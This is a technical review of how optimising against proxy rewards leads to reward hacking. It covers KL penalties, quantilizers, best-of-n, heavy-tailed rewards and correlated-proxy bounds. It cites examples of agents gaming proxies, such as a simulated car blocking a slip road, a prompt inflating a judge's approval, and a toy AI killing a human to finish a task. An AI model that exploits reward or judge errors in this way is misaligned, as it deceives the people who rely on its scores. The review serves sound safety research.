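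The number of models that count as credible depends on a parameter α. The imitator ranks its models by weight and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, it stays in this group forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. For 99% confidence, designers must therefore set α to a hundredth of w, and they have to estimate w without knowing the true model. The true model also has to be among those the imitator considers, but any computer model of a person is likely to be wrong somewhere.

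A smaller α makes the imitator more cautious, so it asks for help more often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all steps, has a finite expected value. Requests must therefore become rare eventually, but the upper bound on that expected sum can be huge. With ten possible actions, w = 1/1,000 and α = 1/100,000, the bound is about 2.4 × 10²⁰, which allows the imitator to ask half the time for 2 × 10²¹ steps.

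The toy example went much better. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for a travel agent's three fussy clients, starting with about half a million possible models of how the agent chose. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help 487 times on average, about 4% of the roughly 12,300 occasions when a client wanted a recommendation. No client left in any of the 20 runs. But the candidate models included the true one by design, and they were a tiny fraction of all possible programs.

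Nobody had a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large language model when Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper. They suggest that a group of separately trained networks might approximate the set of credible models, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible, because all the networks might miss the same possibility.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2026) take a different approach to asking for help in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. Their agent can consult a mentor and apply what it learns to similar situations. They show that, under standard assumptions, it learns safely and effectively even when some mistakes are irreversible. Both approaches need an available human who knows the right answer, but in a truly new situation the human may also be guessing.

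Even a perfect imitation would limit what an agent can achieve. Another commenter on the LessWrong post says that one might happily reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of its steps were not "things I might do". Cohen and colleagues accept this limit and aim only for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

A third commenter compares the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier fail, and suggests penalising divergence at several scales. A conversation would then have to look normal in summary as well as word by word. This might matter because, as a reply under *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* explains, a penalty on tokens keeps the sentences natural, but they can still lead step by step to a plan for cheating. However, a summary penalty would need its own imitator, which would also have small wasted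 probabilities.

Designers can also apply pessimism to the score instead of the reference. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, with extra training to make its scores pessimistic. A KL penalty greatly improved the results with an ordinary reward model, but with the pessimistic one the language model did better without any penalty and performed well despite moving far from its reference. This approach avoids the need to imitate humans perfectly, but the reward model must be pessimistic about the strange answers that an optimiser would find.

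Training a model conservatively at one stage can also worsen its reward hacking at the next. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) found this in *Pessimism's Paradox*, where they trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, conservatively on existing data and then let it continue learning online. Their result is evidence against the common view that a model which stays close to well-supported behaviour is less likely to exploit flaws in a learned reward.

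## Language models measured against their starting policy

Engineers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually measure it against its starting policy, the model as it was before that training. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two responses they prefer. A reward model learns from these comparisons to score responses, and the language model is then trained to score highly. The reward model was mostly trained on responses like those the starting policy writes, so its scores are less reliable for other kinds of responses. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, describe limiting the damage from the reward model's errors as the main purpose of the KL penalty. Beirami and colleagues add that a model with a small divergence from its starting policy largely keeps the abilities it already had.

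*Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025) calls this penalty the most common remedy for errors in the reward, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents it as typical. Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible response, so engineers estimate it from responses the model already generates during training. For each token, they subtract the log-probability under the starting policy from the log-probability under the trained model. They add up the differences for each response and average the totals over many responses. A 200-token response whose tokens are each 5% more likely under the trained model than under the starting policy contributes a total of 200 × log 1.05 ≈ 9.8 nats. Training with the penalty produces this estimate at every step, which is probably why researchers also adopted it as a measure of how much they had optimised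 a model.

### Gold and proxy rewards

Finding out when optimisation starts to do harm requires knowing the true reward, and paying people to judge responses at every stage is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

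The gold score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and let R be the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and has vanished by d = α/β, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, it vanishes at about 7.4 times the KL of the peak. So if best-of-n did best at 4 nats, which is about 147 samples, it would take 24 million samples to lose the whole gain.

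Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats of KL, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples, or 10 nats. They warn that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near zero KL, where its slope is infinite. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. So for a fixed method and proxy, KL was a good guide to when the gold score would start to fall.

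Later evidence supports the square root in the reinforcement learning formula more than the logarithm. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fitted about as well. Gao and colleagues used that quadratic for best-of-n.

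### The same KL from different methods

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to degrade it. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores instead.

KL divergence from the starting policy can mislead when used to compare optimisation methods, because it also counts changes that do nothing for quality. If training only makes a model open every response with "Certainly", which the starting policy does 1% of the time, the divergence is log 100 = 4.6 nats, the same as for choosing the best of about 270 responses.

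Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The penalty kept the model at a lower KL but did not raise the gold score at any given KL. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

We can calculate the divergence directly for best-of-n. Let u be a response's percentile, the share of the starting policy's responses that score lower. All n draws score below that response with probability uⁿ, so best-of-n makes it about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times more likely than the starting policy does. The divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the responses that best-of-n returns, which is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 10 that is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40 nats. The 0.1-quantilizer's divergence is larger, at log 10 = 2.30 nats (3.3 bits).

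| Method | KL divergence in nats | Average percentile | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25-quantilizer | 1.39 | 87.5 | 4 |
| Best-of-10 | 1.40 | 90.9 | 10 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 2.30 | 95.0 | 10 |
| Best-of-26 | 2.30 | 96.3 | 26 |

At equal KL divergence, best-of-n reaches a higher average percentile than a quantilizer. Best-of-10 has a divergence of 1.40 nats, and no policy with that divergence can average above the 90.95th percentile, so best-of-10 is almost as efficient as possible. Best-of-10 and the 0.1-quantilizer both have a density cap of 10, so they give the same guarantee against hidden costs, although their divergences differ by nearly a nat.

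The formula is exact only if the same response never comes up twice and no two scores tie. Otherwise it is an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved. They also showed that, without ties, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ if no response has a probability above δ. With ten samples and δ at one in a million, the error is below 0.0002 nats. With 60,000 samples, as in the largest test by Gao and colleagues, δ has to be about one in 10 billion to keep the error below 0.7 nats. Most long responses are rarer than that, but short ones often are not.

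Tied scores can also cause a large gap. If the score is a test that half of all responses pass, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, even if every response is different. Beirami and colleagues propose an estimate that also uses the starting policy's probability of the selected response. This estimate stays close to the true divergence in their numerical examples.

Even an accurate KL divergence gives no information about where a proxy's errors lie. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy which overrates every response by the same amount does no harm, however strong the selection. A small change can do harm if it exploits one of the proxy's errors. In one system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt raised an automated judge's approval of the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, but the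 system's precision at finding defects did not change.

### How much KL the data can support

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons made a proxy more robust, but found no simple law for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the true rewards of different responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy whose divergence from the reference is at most K nats can then gain at most σ√(2K) on average.

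The amount of data also limits the possible gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and only a share p of those may suit a given prompt. Choosing the best of them gains at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). A KL budget above log(1 + 2pM) therefore brings no further gain, so the useful budget grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If the number of relevant comparisons, pM, rises from 1,000 to a million, the useful budget rises from 7.6 to 14.5 nats and the largest possible gain from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

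To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the comparisons contained random errors. The square root of log M fit clearly better than log M only for the larger proxies. Under either formula, the returns to more data diminish very fast.

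The theory explains why gains level off but not why they fall. Its ideal proxy is the exact average of the true reward given the comparisons, so further optimisation never lowers the true reward on average. The falls that Gao and colleagues observed require a proxy with systematic errors. Aouad and colleagues tested their law only by selecting and reweighting sampled responses, so it remains untested on models trained by reinforcement learning.

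### Rare responses with enormous scores

The limit of σ√(2K) depends on rewards being normally distributed, which makes extreme rewards rare. Kwa and colleagues analyse heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that a response from the starting policy gets a proxy reward above x is 1/x², for every x from 1 upwards. The average reward is then 2, and rewards above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹². Now consider a policy that copies the starting policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise draws from the responses with rewards above a million. This adds at least 1,000 to the average reward. The divergence is about

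0.001 × log(0.001/10⁻¹²) + 0.999 × log 0.999 ≈ 0.02 nats.

If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a policy could gain at most 0.2 for the same 0.02 nats. A policy that goes further into the tail, moving a millionth of its probability to rewards above a billion, also gains at least 1,000 but uses only 0.00003 nats. Such large gains take so few nats because the reward grows faster than the logarithm of its rarity.

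A cap on the density ratio prevents this. The 0.1-quantilizer can raise the chance of a reward above a million only from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹, and its average reward is 6.3. Its KL divergence is over 100 times that of the policy that gains 1,000, so the quantilizer would seem to optimise far harder if judged by KL alone.

If the enormous rewards are errors, the true value hardly changes, because the policy still matches the starting policy 99.9% of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. They prove that the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true value gets no better than at the start, which is a weaker result than the name suggests. Whether the true value gets much worse depends on the other 0.1% of responses.

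They also prove that relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit if true value has light tails but no upper limit, and the proxy's errors have light tails and are independent of true value. They acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent in this way. For instance, a reward model that favours long answers makes its largest errors on answers that are too long.

To see whether rewards have heavy tails in practice, the researchers examined two open reward models. Both models' scores for 16,000 responses by the chat model Llama 7B looked roughly normal. For random strings of tokens, one reward model's scores also looked roughly normal and the other's were ambiguous. The researchers then searched directly for high-scoring strings. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it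 in 1% of responses would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by about 0.02. These results are good evidence against heavy tails in the two reward models, which are small by current standards, but only weak evidence about other sources of reward.

### When harder selection becomes useless or harmful

Tails also affect the results of selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suppose the measure equals the true goal plus an independent error, and ask what happens to the goal as selection keeps only a smaller and smaller fraction of the top scorers on the measure. They call Goodhart's law weak when further selection is useless for the goal and strong when it harms the goal.

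The table shows two cases in which the goal is evenly spread from 0 to 1 and the error averages 0.025. In the middle column, the chance of an error above x falls exponentially, as e^(−40x). In the last column, it falls as a power law, 1/(1 + 20x)³.

| Selected by the measure | Average goal, exponential error | Average goal, power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 2.5% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
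| Top 1 in 24,000 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Top 1 in 7 million | 0.98 | 0.53 |

With exponential errors, each extra 0.1 on the measure is equally hard to reach by error whatever the response's true quality, so the mix of good and bad responses at the top stays the same. With power-law errors, a very high measure almost always comes from an enormous error, and a response's true quality hardly affects whether it scores that high, so selection is little better than picking at random.

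El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors: if the correlation between measure and goal is ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is rough. In the power-law column, where ρ is 0.989, it gives a limit of 15%, but the average goal keeps rising until about the top 4 or 5%. If the goal and the errors were both normal with the same correlation, the measure would remain informative until about the top one in four billion.

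The errors may also be largest for the worst responses. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case of this kind in which the average error is zero at every level of the goal, yet harder selection drives the goal down without limit.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) build on these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that the harmful case is plausibly the default under strong optimisation and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need to limit how far they optimise general-purpose AI. Measurements so far don't establish that the harmful case is the default. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, and true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. One way they measured optimisation was by how weakly they rewarded randomness, which amounts to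 using uniformly random actions as the reference. They also give a stopping rule that provably avoids the fall, but it requires a bound on how much the proxy differs from the true reward. Nobody has such a bound for a capable language model, so Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can locate the breaking point of such a model in advance.

### Replacing scores by ranks

A bounded reward removes the heavy-tail problem, because moving 0.1% of probability can then change the average reward by at most 0.1% of the reward's range. One such reward is a response's percentile under the starting policy. *InfAlign* (2024) trains on rewards calibrated in this way. If ties are negligible, the percentiles of the starting policy's responses are spread evenly from 0 to 1 for any prompt and reward model.

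Scoring responses by percentile also limits how much likelier the KL-penalised policy can make any response, whereas raw scores set no fixed limit. With β = 0.1, the policy multiplies the probability of a response at percentile u (from 0 to 1) by e^(10u) and then rescales. The best response becomes only about ten times likelier than under the starting policy, as with a 0.1-quantilizer. With raw scores and the same β, scoring one point higher than another response multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 22,000.

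Best-of-n fits the same scheme. If the reward is log u and β is 1/(n − 1), the penalised policy multiplies each probability by uⁿ⁻¹ and rescales, which is exactly what best-of-n does. A model could therefore learn to write responses as good as the best of n in a single attempt. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains models to match the best-of-n distribution. It penalises a mixture of the KL divergences in both directions, to balance covering all of that distribution against concentrating on its most likely responses, and it moves the reference during training. Google's Gemma models did better on several benchmarks when trained this way than when trained with other methods of learning from human feedback. *InfAlign* transforms the percentiles to suit how people will use the model, for instance if they will draw several responses and keep the best.

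A drawback of percentiles is that they discard how much better one response is than another. Suppose the responses to one prompt differ only in punctuation and score within 0.01 of each other, while 5% of the responses to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose and score five points lower than the rest. A model trained on raw scores would mainly learn to avoid recommending the dangerous dose. A model trained on percentiles gets the same reward for moving from the 5th to the 50th percentile on either prompt.

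Percentiles keep the order of the scores, so if the responses that exploit a loophole score highest, they also have the highest percentiles. Any response that scores higher than everything the starting policy writes gets a percentile of 1, no matter how much higher it scores. Percentiles are also hard to estimate near the top, since 100 sampled responses cannot separate the best 1% from the best 0.1%. Like bits, percentiles change with the reference.

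### Responses the starting policy rarely writes

Best-of-n can only return responses sampled from the starting policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* measures this limit by the average number of samples needed to get an optimal response to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If the score is accurate, the probability that best-of-n fails to return an optimal response is at most this number divided by n.

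A few hard prompts can dominate the average. Suppose nine prompts in ten take 2 draws on average and the tenth takes 1,000, which gives a coverage of about 102. With 100 samples, the bound exceeds 1 and is therefore uninformative, although best-of-n fails only 9% of the time, almost always on the hard prompt. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n still fails 3.7% of the time.

When the proxy score is inaccurate, drawing more samples also makes best-of-n more likely to pick a response that the proxy overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that the true reward of best-of-n falls short of a good policy's by at most about C/n + ε√n, leaving out constants and a logarithm. C is the good policy's coverage, ε is the proxy's root-mean-square error on the starting policy's responses, and true rewards run from 0 to 1. With C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.2 for 100 samples, 0.33 for 1,000 and 1 for 10,000.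 Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows with √n. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, accuracy first rose and then fell as the number of samples increased.

Tuning the number of samples, n, does not fully solve this, because n controls both the chance of finding a good response and the exposure to errors. Even with the best n, the shortfall can be of the order of ε^(2/3), while other methods can achieve ε. For an error ε of 0.001, that is roughly 0.01 instead of 0.001. Huang and colleagues propose a method that has a separate setting for caution and penalises the average density ratio (the chi-squared divergence) instead of the average of its logarithm. Its guarantee does not get worse as n grows.

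These are worst-case results, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the errors of real reward models may follow patterns that a selection method can exploit. But no selection method can choose a response that was never sampled. If the starting policy writes a correct proof once in a billion attempts, even a perfect judge needs about 700 million samples for a 50% chance of seeing one. A model that had learned to write that proof every time would be only 20.7 nats from its starting policy.

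## Long tasks: comparing actions, visited states or whole plans

A limit that is strict at each step can be very loose over a whole task. Suppose a van's software makes 20 decisions on a trip and quantilizes at each one with q = 0.5, which at most doubles the probability of any option. The probability of a particular sequence of choices can then double 20 times, so the density ratio for the whole trip can reach 2²⁰, or about a million.

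Whether this matters depends on where the hidden harm comes from. Suppose each trip involves 20 decisions between two options. Drivers are equally likely to choose either option, and the software always takes the one that scores higher. If each higher-scoring choice wears the tyres by one unit, drivers cause an average of 10 units of wear per trip and the software causes 20, only twice as much. But if the harm comes from one exact sequence of 20 choices, drivers cause it on average once in 1,048,576 trips, while the software may cause it on every trip. Taylor's bound on hidden costs, applied step by step, covers the tyre wear but not the harmful sequence.

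Designers can quantilize over whole plans instead. With q = 0.5 for the entire trip, no plan becomes more than twice as likely as under the reference distribution. But the software may gain as little as one bit of optimisation from 20 decisions. Spread evenly, that amounts to discarding only the worst 3.4% of options at each decision.

### Limiting the states an agent visits

Kosoy (2018) studies a compromise between these two in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*. The agent moves between states, and the chance of each next state depends only on the current state and the action. The hidden cost depends on the agent's current state, so the relevant comparison is between how much time the agent and the reference spend in each state.

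Suppose the reference's average hidden cost is at most k, and nobody knows which states carry it. In the worst case, all of it belongs to the state whose share of the agent's time has grown by the largest factor. If drivers spend 1% of their time on private tracks and the software spends 10%, a cost that averages k for the drivers can average 10k for the software. A quantilal policy therefore maximises

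average reward − k × (the largest ratio, over all states, of the agent's time there to the reference's).

If an agent could divide its time between states however it liked, the result would be an ordinary quantilizer over states. But an agent has to pass through some states to reach others. Suppose drivers spend 90% of their time on main roads, which earn 0 points an hour, 9% on side streets, which earn 5, and 1% on private tracks, which earn 30. With k = 0.1, a van that could choose its location freely would spend all its time on the tracks. If each hour on a track requires an hour on main roads to get there, the best policy divides its time equally between tracks and main roads. An agent that draws from a top fraction would never choose main roads over side streets in this way, because side streets earn more.

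When later rewards count for less by a fixed percentage per step, a quantilal policy can choose actions from the current state alone, though unlike an ordinary maximiser it may have to choose at random. Kosoy proves that an algorithm can find an exact quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. By this standard, quantilizing over a long task is no harder than maximising. But the algorithm needs a complete list of states and the probabilities of moving between them, which nobody has for a city's traffic.

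Designers must also decide what counts as a state. If the state records only the van's position, the hidden cost cannot depend on how the van got there, and the limit does not restrict the harmful sequence of 20 choices. If the state records the whole trip so far, every plan ends in a different state, and the limit becomes a limit on whole plans, with the same loss of optimisation.

When a language model writes a single answer, its state is all the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to each state. *Correlated Proxies* proves that in this case the KL divergence between visited states equals the KL divergence between action probabilities, summed over the answer. The paper predicts that the two will differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. They can differ only if the description of the state leaves out some of the history.

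### When small changes add up

*Correlated Proxies* includes a simulated task in which comparing actions gives a very different result from comparing visited states. An agent gives insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and its proxy reward favours spending less on insulin. The agent learns to give slightly less insulin each time than the reference does, so its action probabilities stay close to the reference's, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

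In a simple example, van drivers on a main road have a 1% chance each minute of turning into a side street from which they can't return. If nearly all trips start on the main road and each minute counts 1% less than the one before, drivers spend about half their weighted time on the main road. Software that turns off with probability 2% spends only about a third of its weighted time there, though its KL divergence from the drivers is just 0.004 nats per decision. If the probabilities are instead 0.1% and 0.2%, and each minute counts 0.1% less than the one before, trips are effectively ten times as long. The divergence per decision falls to 0.0004 nats, but the software still spends about a third of its weighted time on the main road, compared with half for the drivers.

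If the proxy is higher for side streets but the true reward is higher for the main road, a penalty on the average divergence per decision becomes negligible once the trip is long enough. *Correlated Proxies* uses an example like this to prove that no such penalty can guarantee an agent will do at least as well as the reference. The proof covers KL divergence and a large family of similar measures.

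The theorem applies to the average over steps, and a penalty on the total would not fade in the same way. In the van example, the total is 0.13 nats for both the short and the long trip when later minutes count for less. The KL divergence between visited states cannot exceed this total. This is another reason to follow Cohen and colleagues' advice to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. However, the total can be stricter than necessary because it penalises an agent for reaching the usual places by unusual routes.

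### What a correlated proxy guarantees

*Correlated Proxies* introduced the definition given earlier, in which an agent hacks a proxy when it earns less true reward than the reference policy. The proxy must correlate positively with the true reward, with correlation r, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

In the paper's traffic task, the true goal is short journey times and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. The two are correlated when people drive normally. But a simulated car trained to raise the average speed stops permanently on the slip road to a motorway. The cars behind it never arrive, while motorway traffic stays fast because no one merges. Human drivers hardly ever stop like this, so the behaviour barely affected the correlation.

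Even so, the correlation gives a lower bound on the true reward. To derive it, we measure each reward's gain over the reference in standard deviations of that reward under the reference:

1. The proxy equals r times the true reward plus an error. Under the reference, the error averages zero and has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²).
2. Let χ² be the chi-squared divergence, which is the agent's average density ratio over states and actions, minus one. A change in what the agent visits can raise the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ².
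3. The proxy gain is therefore at most r × (true gain) + √((1 − r²)χ²).
4. Rearranging, the true gain is at least (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the agent gains 0.9 standard deviations of proxy reward. If its density ratio averages 2, then χ² = 1 and the true gain is at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375. If the ratio averages 5, then χ² = 4 and the bound is −0.375, so the agent may have done worse than the reference.

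By step 2, the proxy gain is at most √χ² for an agent at a given distance from the reference. The bound is therefore positive only if the agent's proxy gain exceeds √(1 − r²) times that maximum. This threshold is 60% of the maximum for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3. Even a correlation of 0.99 gives little protection far from the reference. If an agent spends all its time in a state where the reference spends a millionth of its time, its proxy gain must exceed 141 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement.

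Chi-squared divergence penalises visits to states that are rare under the reference much more heavily than KL divergence does. If an agent spends 1% of its time in a state where the reference spends a millionth of its time, this adds 0.09 nats to the KL divergence but 100 to the chi-squared divergence. A quantilizer's cap on the ratio of the agent's probability to the reference's is stricter still. A cap of 10, for example, keeps the chi-squared divergence at 9 or below.

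An agent that maximises the lower bound can always copy the reference, which gives a bound of zero, so the maximum is never negative. But *Correlated Proxies* proves that, for every r between 0 and 1, there are tasks where some policy improves on the reference in both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. There is also no guarantee if the agent visits a state that the reference never visits, because χ² is then infinite.

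### Five simulated tasks

The researchers tested these ideas on five tasks, each with its own reference policy.

| Task | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short journeys | High average speed | Imitator of a standard formula for human driving |
| Pandemic | Health and social costs of lockdown rules | The same without political cost | Imitator of real and hand-written government strategies |
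| Glucose | Low health risk | Low cost of insulin | Imitator of a conventional insulin controller |
| Chatbot | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from one with 70 million | Model trained on example answers |
| Tomatoes | Plants watered | The same plus a bonus for standing in a sprinkler | Agent trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

In every task except the chatbot one, the researchers compared penalties on action probabilities with penalties on visited states and actions. Action probabilities are easy to compute, but nobody can calculate exactly how often an agent visits each state in tasks this large. The researchers therefore trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the agent's states and actions from the reference's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the density ratio between the two distributions.

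The next table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using whichever penalty weight did best. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
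| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every agent trained without a penalty did far worse than its reference. In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented this, but the agent did no better than the reference. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward. This is expected in a task where small changes in dose accumulate.

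In traffic, the choice of penalty made little difference. The four penalised agents in the table scored between −1.33 and −1.15, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.10, while the reference scored −2.28. In the pandemic task, all the penalties kept the agent close to what governments had done. The best score, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone, and was only a fifth of the way from the reference's score to that of the agent trained on the true reward.

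For the chatbot, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing states, so only the choice between KL and chi-squared matters. The median results were close, but the KL penalty was less reliable. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, one KL-trained chatbot's answers beat the reference's only 12% of the time, while all five chi-squared runs won about 52% to 54% of comparisons.

The researchers chose the best penalty weight by looking at the true reward, which real designers cannot do. The results depend heavily on this weight. In traffic, halving the best weight for the chi-squared penalty on states and actions let some runs collapse, and quartering it lowered the median from −1.15 to −54.35.

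They also never varied the quality of a reference. Their additional tests changed only technical settings, such as whether the discriminator or the agent trained first. So the experiments are good evidence that the kind of comparison matters, but they don't show how much worse an agent would do with a poorer or narrower reference. This question is most pressing for the tomato task, because its reference came from training on the true reward, and designers who could do that would not need a proxy.

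### Preparing for the worst true reward

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* reuses the same tasks and reference policies but trains the agent differently. It considers every possible true reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference, and trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of them. In standard deviations, the true gain in this worst case is

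r × (proxy gain) − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − (proxy gain)²).

For the agent with r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.9, this gives 0.46 when χ² = 1 and −0.35 when χ² = 4, compared with 0.375 and −0.375 from the earlier bound. The new formula is exact, so it is never lower than the earlier bound. Both are positive exactly when the proxy gain exceeds √((1 − r²)χ²), so the new formula guarantees an improvement for the same agents as before and changes only the size of the guarantee.

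The follow-up also found a fault in the original experiments. In the traffic task, the discriminator's loss stayed at about 1.4 throughout training, which is what a network gets by guessing (2 × log 2 ≈ 1.39). With many more training steps per round, the loss fell below 0.2. So in that task, the original agent had trained with a poor estimate of how far its states were from the reference's. The original paper reports that its discriminator was accurate when checked in the glucose task.

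The new method improved the worst case from the original method's −19,600 standard deviations to −268 in the traffic task, and from −27.5 to −1.7 in the glucose task. These figures exclude states that the reference never visits, where the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be. The original method's traffic agent spent about 0.04% of its time in such states, and the new method's spent none.

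All of these worst-case figures are negative, as they are in the other three tasks. The theory therefore does not guarantee that any of the agents was better than its reference, although nearly all of them were when measured by true reward. By that measure, the new method did slightly worse than the original in the traffic, tomato and chatbot tasks. It did slightly better in the glucose task and better in the pandemic task, where the original fell below the reference in this comparison.

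Designers also have to choose r without knowing the true reward. The researchers tried a range of values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. An agent that relies on the proxy far too little (r too low) can do as badly as one that relies on it far too much (r too high). In the tomato task, where the reference scored 5.96, training with r = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, but r = 0.1 gave 0.13 and r = 0.9 gave 0.37.

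### A rare act that makes later steps easier

Long tasks can also make an extremely unlikely act almost certain. In a toy model, an AI has to build a tower by adding one brick at each of N steps, with a human standing nearby. Under the reference distribution, at each step the AI adds a sound brick with probability 1/4, adds a wobbly brick with probability 1/4, and kills the human and adds a sound brick with probability p = 10⁻²⁰. Otherwise it does nothing. We then keep only the plans that finish the tower, which is the same as quantilizing over whole plans with q equal to the share of plans that succeed.

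Suppose first that both kinds of brick stay up. Killing the human then makes no later step easier, and the chance that a finished plan contains no killing is 1/(1 + 2p)ᴺ. The chance of a killing is about 10⁻¹⁸ for a tower of 75 bricks and reaches one half only after about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ steps.

Now suppose the human knocks the tower down whenever the AI adds a wobbly brick. Only sound bricks work while the human is alive, so a quarter of moves succeed at each step, compared with half after a killing. Relative to using only sound bricks, a killing multiplies the probability of finishing by 4p at the step where it happens and by 2 at every later step. Summed over every step at which a killing could happen, this gives odds of about 4p × 2ᴺ to 1 that a finished plan includes one.

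| Steps | Chance that a finished plan includes a killing |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 70 | 98% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

Safety training that halves p allows only one more step. For a tower of 1,000 bricks, p would have to be around 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻³⁰¹. The result is much the same if the AI can kill only at the first step, or if the task is a maze and the harmful act opens a shortcut that halves the distance.

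The quantilizer's cost bound does not reveal this. Under the reference, a 75-step plan includes a killing with probability of about 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. If only sound bricks work, about one plan in 10⁴² succeeds, so the bound on the probability of a killing is about 7 × 10²³. This bound is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. If both kinds of brick work, one plan in 2⁷⁵ succeeds and the bound is about 28,000, which is also useless, although the true risk is only 10⁻¹⁸.

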